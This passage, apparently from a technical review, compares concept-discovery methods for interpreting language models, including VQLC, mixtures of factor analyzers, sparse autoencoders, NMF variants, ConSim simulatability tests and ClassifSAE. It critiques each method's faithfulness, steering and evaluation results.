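If the encoder and decoder left their inputs unchanged, both terms would be the k-means error. VQLC is therefore close to k-means with a learned change of coordinates. The new coordinates can give more weight to some properties, but a token that combines two properties still gets only one code.

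The experiments cover 12 settings, testing each of four models on three datasets of film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned for each task, while Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B received the task as a prompt. All hidden states come from the last layer.

Yu and colleagues measured time and memory on film reviews with Qwen:

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
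| VQLC, 500,000 tokens | 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| k-means, 500,000 tokens | 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Hierarchical clustering | 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens | 229 GB for 200,000 tokens |

Hierarchical clustering failed beyond 200,000 tokens. VQLC saves memory by processing the tokens in small batches, but some versions of k-means do the same, so VQLC's advantage is less fundamental over k-means than over hierarchical clustering.

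### What happens when a concept is removed?

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues took the vector from which the model makes its decision, removed the direction of its assigned concept, and measured the change in the model's confidence. They removed the direction by projection, whereas LACOAT subtracts the whole concept vector. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 1) and the concept vector is (4, 0), subtraction overshoots and gives (−1, 1), while projection gives (0, 1). *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) also replaced subtraction with projection when it used LACOAT as a baseline.

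Averaging the published results over the three datasets gives:

| Change in confidence | VQLC | k-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

VQLC had the largest effect in seven of the 12 settings, including five of the six with generative models. Its effect averaged 0.34 overall, compared with 0.31 for k-means and 0.33 for hierarchical clustering. About two thirds of its lead over k-means came from one setting, BERT on news topics.

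The methods score almost the same on the fine-tuned models. If a classifier goes from near certainty to guessing, its confidence falls by about 0.5 with two classes and 0.75 with four. Every method lowered it by 0.47 to 0.51 on the two-class tasks, and all but one result was between 0.72 and 0.75 on the four-class news topics task. Each method seems to remove nearly all the information the classifier uses to identify the class. This is easy in the last layer, where the classes are already well separated, and it doesn't require a good concept.

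Larger differences between methods are possible on the generative models, where VQLC has a real but mostly small advantage. However, its concept vector is an average of encoder outputs, while the projection removes that vector from the original hidden state. The encoder is designed to keep the two spaces similar, but the training objective doesn't force a direction to represent the same thing in both.

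Three language models also ranked the explanations for 50 examples in each setting. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the 12 settings, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. The published prompt has a slot for each method's name, so the models may have been shown which method produced each explanation.

### Comparing the codebook with a sparse autoencoder

Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with public SAEs for two newer models. In the main comparison, they assigned each token to its most active SAE feature, averaged the hidden states of all tokens assigned to that feature, and removed the average. This turns the SAE into a hard clustering method and discards its main advantage, that a token can have several active features. In an appendix, they ran a more natural test, setting the most active features to zero and decoding the result.

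| Change in confidence, Qwen3.5-2B | News topics | Film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SAE, average for the top feature | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| SAE, top feature set to zero | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| SAE, top five features set to zero | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Removing a VQLC concept usually has a larger effect than removing SAE features, but not always. On toxic comments, setting five SAE features to zero changed the model's confidence slightly more than VQLC did, but it changed only 28% of the predictions, while VQLC changed 57%. On news topics with Gemma-3-4B, removing only the top SAE feature had a larger effect than removing a VQLC concept (0.20 against 0.18).

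We should also expect removing a cluster average to have a large effect. The average contains everything its tokens share, including what is common to all hidden states in that layer, while a single SAE feature is meant to isolate one property. Removing the average of all the hidden states would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the change is unrelated to the concept.

### Regions with their own directions

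Another solution is to keep the clusters but describe the variation inside each one. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, who all worked on the paper, also developed the Semi-NMF method for groups of neurons.

Each region *k* has a centre **μ**ₖ and a matrix Wₖ whose columns are a few local directions. The model assumes that an activation in the region is

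**a** = **μ**ₖ + Wₖ**z** + noise

where **z** holds the activation's coordinates along the local directions. The coordinates can be positive or negative. The method then works as follows:

1. **Find starting centres.** K-means runs on four million activations from the residual stream.
2. **Fit the regions.** Gradient descent adjusts the centres, the local directions, the noise and each region's overall share πₖ to make 100 million activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues used about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each.
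3. **Assign a new activation.** Region *k* receives the weight rₖ = πₖpₖ(**a**) / Σⱼ πⱼpⱼ(**a**), where pₖ(**a**) is the probability density of **a** under that region's model. The weights add up to 1.
4. **Find its local coordinates.** A weighted least-squares fit to **a** − **μ**ₖ gives **z**ₖ, with a slight pull towards zero.
5. **Rebuild it.** The result is Σₖ rₖ(**μ**ₖ + Wₖ**z**ₖ).

This is still a factorization A ≈ UVᵀ. The columns of V are all the centres and local directions (about 88,000 vectors for 8,000 regions), and the rows of U contain the weights and weighted coordinates.

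In the example with chairs and apples, two regions are now enough. Their centres are (0, 1) for singular words and (4, 1) for plural words, and each region has the local direction (0, 1). "Apple" is one step up from the singular centre and "chair" is one step down, so the rebuilding error is zero. The region represents whether the word is singular or plural, and the local coordinate represents which object it names.

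This answers much of the objection to hard clusters, mostly through the local directions, because the model usually assigns a vector to a single region even though the weights allow a mixture. But the model has to learn the food direction twice, once in each region, and nothing in it marks the two copies as the same concept. With thousands of regions, a property such as sentiment could have thousands of unconnected copies.

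The local directions are also not unique, because rotating them within their subspace and rotating the coordinates to match gives exactly the same model. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the subspace as a whole, although single directions often look meaningful. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, steering towards the centre of one region promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One of the region's local directions promotes "fantasy" and "realms", and another promotes "detective" and "spy".

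### Do the regions match concepts?

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Adding regions made most of them narrow in Gemma-2-2B, but most stayed broad in Llama-3.1-8B even with 32,000 regions.

Larger concepts were still split across several regions. Happiness, surprise and other emotions had separate, neighbouring regions, which would have to be combined to get the concept "emotion". When a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

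SAEs have a similar problem. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped similar concept vectors in published SAEs and counted how many dimensions each group needed to capture 80% of its variance. The median group had 2.18 vectors for each dimension needed in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. To address this, the paper proposes an SAE whose directions switch on in groups. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead keeps the SAE unchanged and clusters its concept vectors into subspaces afterwards.

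Shafran and colleagues report that MFA is much more interpretable than SAEs. They split 50 activations into parts with each method and calculated the share of the parts' total length that came from interpretable parts, which was 96% for MFA and 29% for SAEs. However, they tested interpretability differently for the two methods. For SAEs, a language model checked whether each feature's existing description fitted the context. For MFA's local part, people judged whether the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours in the region but not with the most distant points. An MFA activation also has only two parts to interpret, so the result is better evidence that MFA gives simpler descriptions than it is for the exact size of the gap.

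Adding local directions, as MFA does, clearly improves on plain clustering. With the same number of regions, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times MFA's squared error. The comparison with SAEs is less clear, because the paper describes SAEs as more accurate in every setting, but in its figures the largest MFA has lower error in two of the four layers. In one of these, layer 8 of Llama, even k-means had less than a third of the SAE's error, which suggests something about that SAE or its inputs was unusual.

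### Locating what the model uses

Localization uses activation patching to test whether a method can isolate the part of a hidden state that carries a particular piece of information. If it can, patching in only that part from another prompt should change the answer in a predictable way. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from an existing benchmark. RAVEL covers facts about places, so an intervention might change a city's continent without changing its language. In MCQA, the information to isolate is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

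PCA, SAEs and MFA learn their dictionaries without labels, and a mask trained on labelled examples then selects the useful components. The table also includes two fully supervised methods. DBM trains a mask directly on the hidden state's coordinates, and DAS learns a subspace for the task.

| Accuracy (%) | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
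| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

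MFA beat the SAEs on every task and DBM on five of eight. It even beat DAS on the continent task for both models. But Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs, with only 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training data, while the SAEs were public ones trained on general text. This difference in data probably explains some of MFA's lead over the SAEs.

It is also unclear how much combining regions with local directions helps. On RAVEL with Gemma, the region centres alone did as well as the full model. A single factor analyzer, which has directions but only one region for all the data, also matched MFA on RAVEL.

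MCQA looks like better evidence for combining centres with local directions. Accuracy for Gemma fell from 80% to 39% with the centres alone and to 35% with a single factor analyzer for all the data. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need local directions in separate regions. But PCA also uses one set of directions for all the data, and it scored 77.9% on the same task. The single factor analyzer had at most 50 directions, no more than one MFA region, so it may have failed because it had too few directions rather than because they were global.

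### Steering towards a place

For steering, Shafran and colleagues used only the centres. Instead of adding a direction, they moved the hidden state part of the way towards a centre:

**a** → (1 − α)**a** + α**μ**ₖ

The steering test covered 250 randomly chosen concepts per layer at 15 strengths each, and every text started with "I think that". A language model scored how well each text fitted the concept's label and how fluent it was. MFA's median combined score was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in one of the two Llama layers. The gain came from a better fit to the label, and the text was usually slightly less fluent. Both ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, and a prompt that named the concept did better than any of the unsupervised methods.

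Scores depend on the type of intervention. In a smaller test on Gemma by Shafran and colleagues, moving the hidden state towards MFA centres scored 0.24, while adding the centres to it scored 0.12. For SAE features, the scores were 0.18 and 0.20 respectively. The centres seem to work as places in activation space, while SAE features work slightly better as directions.

Moving a hidden state towards a place also erases part of the original state, half of it at α = 0.5. This does little harm after "I think that", which has almost no content, but it could do much more harm in the middle of a long answer.

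These interventions don't use the local directions, which are the part of MFA that addresses the objection to hard clusters, so the steering results are evidence only for the cluster centres. Ordinary k-means centres might steer almost as well, since MFA starts its training from them, but the comparison did not include them.

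## Do factorizations explain text classifiers better than sparse autoencoders?

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used the same test to compare factorizations and SAEs on text classifiers, whereas Shafran and colleagues tested their regions and SAE features in different ways. The *ConSim* team showed a language model an explanation of a classifier and measured how well the model could then predict the classifier's outputs. NMF ranked first, but in 2026 some of the same team found serious problems with the test.

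### How ConSim works

ConSim automates the kind of simulatability test that Fel and colleagues ran with people for CRAFT. A language model, called the simulator, takes the place of the participants. Each full prompt has three parts:

1. **Introduction.** The simulator reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. **Learning.** It sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. Some prompts also list the concepts that contributed to each prediction.
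3. **Evaluation.** It predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. These come without explanations, which could give away the answer.

The score is the share of new texts on which the simulator's answer matches the classifier's, whether or not the classifier was right. The classifier got about half the texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score about 50%.

One published prompt covers a T5 model that sorts short biographies into ten occupations. NMF learned 20 concepts for this model, and the prompt describes each concept by the five words that activate it most strongly. It lists two important concepts for "dentist", one with the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and the other with "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". The second is potentially much more useful to the simulator, which could not predict from the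 task alone that this classifier associates Indian names and places with dentists.

The experiments used four datasets: the biographies, two sets of film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and a set of tweets that express emotions. The five models were DistilBERT, T5, Llama-3-8B, and versions of DistilBERT and T5 fine-tuned to have the non-negative activations that NMF requires.

Poché and colleagues compared NMF with an SAE, PCA, SVD and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent. They also tested raw neurons as concepts, and prompts with no explanation. Each method learned one dictionary for all the classes, whereas CRAFT and COCKATIEL learn one per class. The dictionaries had between 3 and 500 concepts, and the researchers used a separate set of texts to choose the best size for each method and dataset. Prompts included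 only concepts with at least 5% of the total importance for at least one class, measured by gradient times input.

In some prompts, the researchers also replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to make the simulator rely on the explanations instead of classifying the texts by itself.

### NMF comes first, on two modified models

Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues compared each pair of methods only under identical conditions. They ranked each method by how many others it matched or beat at least half the time. The table shows the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, based on about 24,000 experimental settings.

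| Setting | NMF | SAE | ICA | Raw neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT, non-negative | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5, non-negative | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| IMDB, all models | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

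NMF ranked first on all four datasets and in a smaller set of experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro as simulators. PCA and SVD did worse overall than giving the simulator no explanation, so a poor explanation can apparently mislead it.

NMF's overall rank comes entirely from the fine-tuned, non-negative versions of DistilBERT and T5, and raw neurons beat it on one of them. Raw neurons ranked fourth on the ordinary versions of both models but first and second on the non-negative ones. This suggests that the fine-tuning made the neurons easier to interpret. If so, part of NMF's success may come from the change to the model rather than the factorization.

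The SAE was also an old design with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, much like the one Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023. Poché and colleagues say their results probably underestimate SAEs. The ranking also ignores the size of each win, so a method that is slightly better in most settings ranks above one that is much better in a few.

The explanations helped when the prompt hid the real class names but made no clear difference when it included them. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself, without using the concepts.

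### Simulators can solve the task themselves

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* by repeating and extending the experiments. They used public classifiers without the non-negative fine-tuning, so they replaced NMF with Semi-NMF. Their main simulator was Qwen-3.5-9B, and they drew 50 random samples of texts per setting instead of five.

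As before, the SAE, ICA and Semi-NMF ranked above the no-explanation baseline, and PCA and SVD ranked near the bottom. But this time the SAE came first with both the original prompt format and a revised one. Semi-NMF came third with the original format and second with the revised one.

When the class names were visible, the SAE beat each of the other five methods in 60% to 66% of the comparisons, but its average lead in accuracy was only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Of the ten pairings among the other methods, only ICA's lead over SVD was statistically significant, so semi-NMF was not reliably better than PCA.

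The gaps are small partly because the simulator does well without any information about the classifier. On several datasets, it scored above 70% when the prompt contained only a task description and the class names. Always giving the correct label would score 50%, so the simulator must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Probably either both models misread the same ambiguous texts or some of the dataset labels are wrong.

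Adding examples and explanations changed few answers. On average, two versions of the prompt led to the same answer on 77% to 90% of the texts. This was clearest on IMDB, where simulators gave a review's true label more than 90% of the time, whether they were given no explanation or a list of concepts. The classifier was wrong on half of these reviews, so the simulators agreed with it only 45% to 53% of the time.

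One example compares explanations of how a classifier distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons. The SAE's main concept for dentists had words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept had "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and it counted as evidence against "dentist". The SAE's concept is much easier to understand, but simulators scored 71.2% with either method.

This result may occur because the simulator does not use the concepts, or because they add nothing useful to what it can already infer. Any capable language model can infer that a biography mentioning teeth probably belongs to a dentist. To predict the classifier's mistakes, it would need less obvious information, such as the link between dentists and Indian place names.

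When Poché and colleagues explicitly told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it disagreed, its scores generally fell. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral comments. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 gained about as little from explanations as Qwen did, while Llama-3.1-8B usually did worse with them. None of these simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of the concepts.

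### Hidden class names create another shortcut

Hiding the class names removes the first shortcut, because the simulator can't answer "Class_0" without knowing what it means. But an explanation can then raise the score just by revealing which class is which.

To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues made each class its own concept. For example, linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" reveals the class name, so the simulator can again classify the biographies by itself. Although this explanation contains nothing about how the classifier works, it beat every real method when the names were hidden, scoring 2.2 points above the SAE and 13.8 points above no explanation. When the names were visible, its lead over no explanation was 0.2 points, which was not significant.

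The original NMF prompt has the same weakness. For nine of the ten occupations, all except "physician", one of the important concepts has the occupation's name among its five words. If the class names were hidden, this explanation would reveal almost all of them. Removing the exact names would not fix the problem, because "dental" and "teeth" would still identify dentists.

ConSim's original ranking therefore probably measures, to a large extent, how clearly each method's concepts indicate the classes. This clarity is useful, and PCA and SVD may do badly because their concepts often mix evidence about several classes. But indicating the classes clearly falls far short of explaining the classifier's decisions.

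No one has tested whether NMF still outperforms SAEs on unmodified models. Semi-NMF is not a close substitute for NMF, because its sign constraint has little effect by itself. For future tests, Poché and colleagues recommend including the class names as a baseline, using more of the classifier's mistakes, and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve alone.

### ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept use the classifier's output

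Unlike NMF, ICA and ordinary SAEs, another group of methods uses the classifier's predictions during training, to find concepts that matter to the output.

The earliest of these is usually called ConceptSHAP, after the importance score that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced along with it. Each coefficient is the dot product of the activation and a concept vector, or zero if that product falls below a threshold. A small network *g* then tries to rebuild the activation from the coefficients, in place of multiplying by Vᵀ, and the rest of the classifier makes a prediction from the result. The completeness of a set of concepts is

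η = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the full model's accuracy. The training objective rewards concepts that are complete, close to real examples and different from one another.

The importance of a concept is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average increase in completeness from adding the concept, over every order in which the concepts could be added. With *m* concepts,

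sₖ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S with k) − η(S)]

where S runs over all sets of concepts that don't include *k*.

Suppose an "awful" concept alone gives a completeness of 0.6, an "excellent" concept alone gives 0.5, and both together give 0.9. "Awful" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its importance is the average, 0.5. By the same calculation, "excellent" scores 0.4, and the two scores add up to 0.9. The method also works when concepts matter only in combination. If each gave 0 alone but both together gave 1, each would score 0.5.

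Yeh and colleagues applied concept discovery to a convolutional network that classified IMDB reviews, using ten-word excerpts. Together, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Two were negative, with frequent words such as "worst" and "not", and two were positive, with words such as "love" and "excellent". Adding five excerpts from the "worst" concept to each test review lowered the average positive score from 0.52 to 0.10. The excerpts therefore affect the classifier, but we would expect almost any strongly negative text to do the same.

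Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, argue that such concepts may only correlate with the prediction. They compare this to ice cream sales, which rise with sunburn because hot weather causes both. Their method, HI-Concept, builds on ConceptSHAP by also training for accurate reconstruction and by adding a reward for concepts whose removal changes the prediction:

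reward = Σ |h(*g*(**u**)) − h(*g*(**u** without concept *k*))|

Here h is the rest of the classifier, and the sum runs over texts and removed concepts. For a BERT classifier of news topics, this reward raised the average change in the class probabilities from 0.029 to 0.058. The average change for ConceptSHAP was 0.025. The classifier still made its original prediction from the reconstructed activations 99.9% of the time.

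The reward is almost the same as the test, so a high test score is unsurprising. The reconstruction network *g* is also trained for this reward, so it could learn to produce an activation that changes the prediction whenever a concept is missing. Some of the measured effect might therefore come from *g* rather than from how the classifier uses the concept.

Four annotators chose up to three words that they thought had caused each of 100 predictions. HI-Concept gave these words about twice as much weight as ConceptSHAP did (0.83 against 0.41). This shows that HI-Concept's explanations agree better with human expectations, which may not match what the classifier uses.

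### ClassifSAE

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, use the classifier's predictions to train an SAE. Their method, ClassifSAE, starts with a Top-k SAE that has twice as many concepts as the hidden state has dimensions and allows ten to be active at once. It then makes two changes:

- **A built-in classifier.** A linear layer has to reproduce the original model's predictions from a small group of concepts, which encourages the SAE to put the relevant information there. Only this group counts as the explanation.
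- **A limit on how often concepts are active.** Training penalizes any concept that is active on more than 10% of the texts in a batch.

The comparison includes seven models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. It uses four datasets, which cover news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Every method could use up to 20 concepts, taken near the end of the model. After the ordinary SAE was trained, a simple classifier selected the 20 concepts to keep.

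Le Bail and colleagues measured how often the reconstructed activation led to the original prediction, and how often removing a concept changed the prediction on texts where that concept was active. To measure interpretability, they used a separate language model to calculate how similar in meaning the texts that activate a concept are. In the table, zero is the average similarity of texts in the dataset. Averaging the published results over the seven models gives:

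| Method | Predictions preserved | Predictions changed by removing a concept | Text similarity | Texts that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Top-k SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

ClassifSAE had the highest text similarity on all of the seven models except Llama. HI-Concept generally had the largest effect on predictions, but on Llama, removing a ClassifSAE concept changed 17.6% of predictions, compared with 7.3% for HI-Concept. On Mistral-7B, removing a concept from the ordinary SAE changed slightly more predictions than removing one from ClassifSAE (11.6% against 11.3%).

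ClassifSAE helped explain why a model classified an article about Lithuania's basketball team beating the United States as world news instead of sport. Two sports concepts were active, but so was a concept linked to world news, which responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the agency with world news.

The averages are harder to compare across methods. ICA's coefficients are almost never exactly zero, so all its concepts count as active on every text. Its 3.1% is therefore an average over the whole dataset, while ClassifSAE's 13.4% applies only to the 9% of texts where a concept is active. Multiplying 13.4% by 9% suggests that removing one ClassifSAE concept changes roughly 1.2% of all predictions, fewer than for ICA. Le Bail and colleagues chose their measure to avoid penalizing important concepts that are rarely active,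 which is reasonable, but which method looks better depends on that choice.

The text similarity score also favours narrow concepts, because texts about one subject resemble each other more than texts drawn from half the dataset do. This helps ClassifSAE, which is trained to keep its concepts rare.

### Why the two comparisons differ

ICA tied with the SAE for second place in ConSim but had by far the lowest text similarity in Le Bail and colleagues' comparison. Much of this difference may come from how the tests treat concepts with small coefficients. ConSim describes each concept by its most extreme words and leaves out unimportant concepts, so it matters little there that ICA gives every concept a nonzero coefficient in every text.

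Dictionary size also matters. ConSim chose the best size for each method, which was often very large, and then showed only the important concepts. Le Bail and colleagues limited every method to 20 concepts. This limit disadvantages the ordinary SAE, which learned to reconstruct activations with thousands of concepts but could then keep only 20. That may be why it preserved fewer predictions than ICA on all seven models.

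ClassifSAE also has the advantage of learning from the classifier's predictions, so its lead supports this kind of training at least as much as it supports SAEs. In tests on Pythia-1B, adding the built-in classifier produced most of the increase in causal effect, and limiting activity produced most of the increase in text similarity. One could probably add similar terms to a factorization, as FACE does for images.

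Le Bail and colleagues did not test NMF or Semi-NMF, although they describe COCKATIEL, and they did not test the class names as concepts. A dictionary of class names would preserve every prediction, and removing the active concept would probably change most of them. HI-Concept's concepts may already be close to class names. Zhao and colleagues found that these concepts had more effect when their number was close to the number of classes, and that in later layers most corresponded to a single class. ClassifSAE's published examples do include narrower topics, such as cybersecurity within technology news, but the averages don't show how common these are.

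The best direct evidence for an unmodified classifier comes from the 2026 experiments, where the SAE beat Semi-NMF by less than two points. That lead is too small to settle the question, especially because the experiments used language models in place of people.

Even people who know SAEs well can find them hard to use. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five PhD students spent half an hour exploring a BERT news classifier through an SAE with 6,144 features. Some complained that features made no sense or that a feature's behaviour was hard to reproduce. When they copied a highlighted passage into the tool's test box, the feature could respond differently because the surrounding words were missing. A factorization of the same token vectors would also have this problem.

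## Do factorizations compete with sparse autoencoders inside generative models?

Simulatability tests like ConSim's don't suit models that write text, so researchers instead test whether a concept responds to text that fits its label and whether steering with it produces such text. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran et al., 2025) uses these two tests to compare Semi-NMF with SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. Semi-NMF did about as well as public SAEs on the first test and better on the second.

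### Concepts as groups of neurons

The method factorizes MLP activations, so each row of A corresponds to a token and each column to a neuron. A concept vector **vₖ** gives every neuron a weight. At each training step, the algorithm keeps the 1% of these weights with the largest absolute values (5% in GPT-2, which has fewer neurons) and sets the rest to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so each of its concepts is a group of about 143 neurons. A negative weight means the neuron's activation is negative when the concept is present.

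The MLP multiplies its activations by W₂ to produce an update to the residual stream. If **a** ≈ u₁**v₁** + … + u_k**v_k**, the update (leaving out the bias) is

W₂**a** ≈ u₁**f₁** + … + u_k**f_k**, with **fₖ** = W₂**vₖ**

Each concept is therefore both a pattern of neuron activity and a direction in the residual stream. Suppose a concept contains two neurons with weights 2 and −1, and these neurons add the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 1) to the residual stream. The concept's direction is 2(1, 0) − (−1, 1) = (3, −1), and a researcher can see which neurons produce it. An SAE trained on the residual stream also gives directions, but it does not link them to particular neurons.

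Shafran and colleagues learned dictionaries of 100 to 400 concepts from only 200 sentences. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. One concept in Llama responded to the word "resonate", and another to descriptions of historical records. Starting the algorithm from k-means clusters instead of random values cut the average number of iterations in Llama from 3,325 to 1,484, with little effect on the test scores.

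### Do the concepts respond to the right text?

For the detection test, GPT-4o-mini labelled each concept from the inputs with the largest coefficients. It then wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the concept vector and any token's activation. The detection score compares the averages of these values:

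S = log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.05, the ratio is 6 and the score is about 1.8, using natural logarithms. A score below zero means the concept responds more to the neutral sentences.

More than 75% of the Semi-NMF concepts scored above zero. With 100 concepts in Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. So a typical first-layer concept was about 20 times as active on sentences that fit it as on neutral ones, compared with 1.6 times in the last layer. Semi-NMF generally matched or beat public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and it beat SAEs that had 100 features and were trained on the same 200 sentences.

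The score can rank a concept with a weak response above one with a much stronger response. A concept with averages of 0.02 and 0.001 scores 3.0, while one with averages of 0.6 and 0.1 scores only 1.8. The test also compares activations directly with each method's concept vectors, which leaves out the SAE's encoder and its ability to set weak responses to exactly zero.

The choice of sparsity matters less for detection than the paper suggests. Shafran and colleagues say that keeping 1% of the weights works best for both detection and steering. It gave the best steering scores in all five Llama layers they checked, but keeping 10% gave better detection scores in four of six layers. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between concepts.

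### Steering with neuron groups

For the steering test, the model continued the words "I think that" while the researchers amplified one concept. They adjusted the strength until the next-token probabilities changed by one of seven set amounts, which makes vectors of different lengths comparable. They generated eight texts at each amount for both the concept and its negative, or 112 texts per concept.

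GPT-4o-mini scored each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A text that scores 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency gets 0. Each concept's final score is its best over the 14 combinations of strength and sign.

The comparison also included difference-in-means, a supervised method. It averages the token vectors from 72 sentences that express a concept, does the same for 72 neutral sentences, and uses the difference as the steering direction. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means.

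All these successes are relative, because the scores were low. Semi-NMF's average combined score in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2. A perfectly fluent text would need a concept score of only about 0.25 to reach 0.45. Steering in early layers often changed the topic but damaged fluency, because every later layer then received altered inputs.

### Were the SAEs at a disadvantage?

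The two methods steered towards different concepts. Shafran and colleagues tested all 100 Semi-NMF concepts but only 100 random features from each public SAE. A dictionary with thousands of features contains many that are rare or hard to describe, whereas 100 concepts learned from 200 sentences will mostly describe the sentences' most prominent patterns. A random sample fairly estimates the quality of a typical SAE feature, but someone who wants to steer a model towards, say, legal language would search the dictionary for the best one. The test doesn't show which method would steer better after such a search.

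Keeping the best of 14 results also raises every score. Suppose a useless vector has a 5% chance of appearing to work in each combination. If the chances are independent, it will appear to work at least once 51% of the time. The same rule applies to every method, but methods with more variable results gain more from it. The baselines don't include a set of random directions, which would have shown how much of each score is luck.

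The labels for later layers make the test easier for all methods. In those layers, GPT-4o-mini wrote the label from the vocabulary tokens whose logits the concept direction raises or lowers most, so adding the direction makes the model use those tokens. In the last layer, very little computation remains between the steering vector and the logits, so the test mostly checks whether the label describes the vector accurately.

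The SAEs of equal size were trained in conditions that suit SAEs badly, so the comparison with them is less fair than it looks. The researchers trained 252 of them and still had trouble finding settings that avoided both overly dense features and features that were never active. They attribute this to the small dictionary and dataset. The result is good evidence that Semi-NMF works better with very little data, but it doesn't extend to SAEs trained on billions of tokens.

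Difference-in-means can use the same labels as Semi-NMF, so comparing the two avoids the problem of different concepts. However, difference-in-means averages over every token in a sentence. If only one token in 20 expresses the concept, that token makes up 5% of the average, and the rest comes from whatever else the sentences have in common. Increasing the steering strength amplifies both parts equally. A supervised method that learned only from the relevant tokens might do better.

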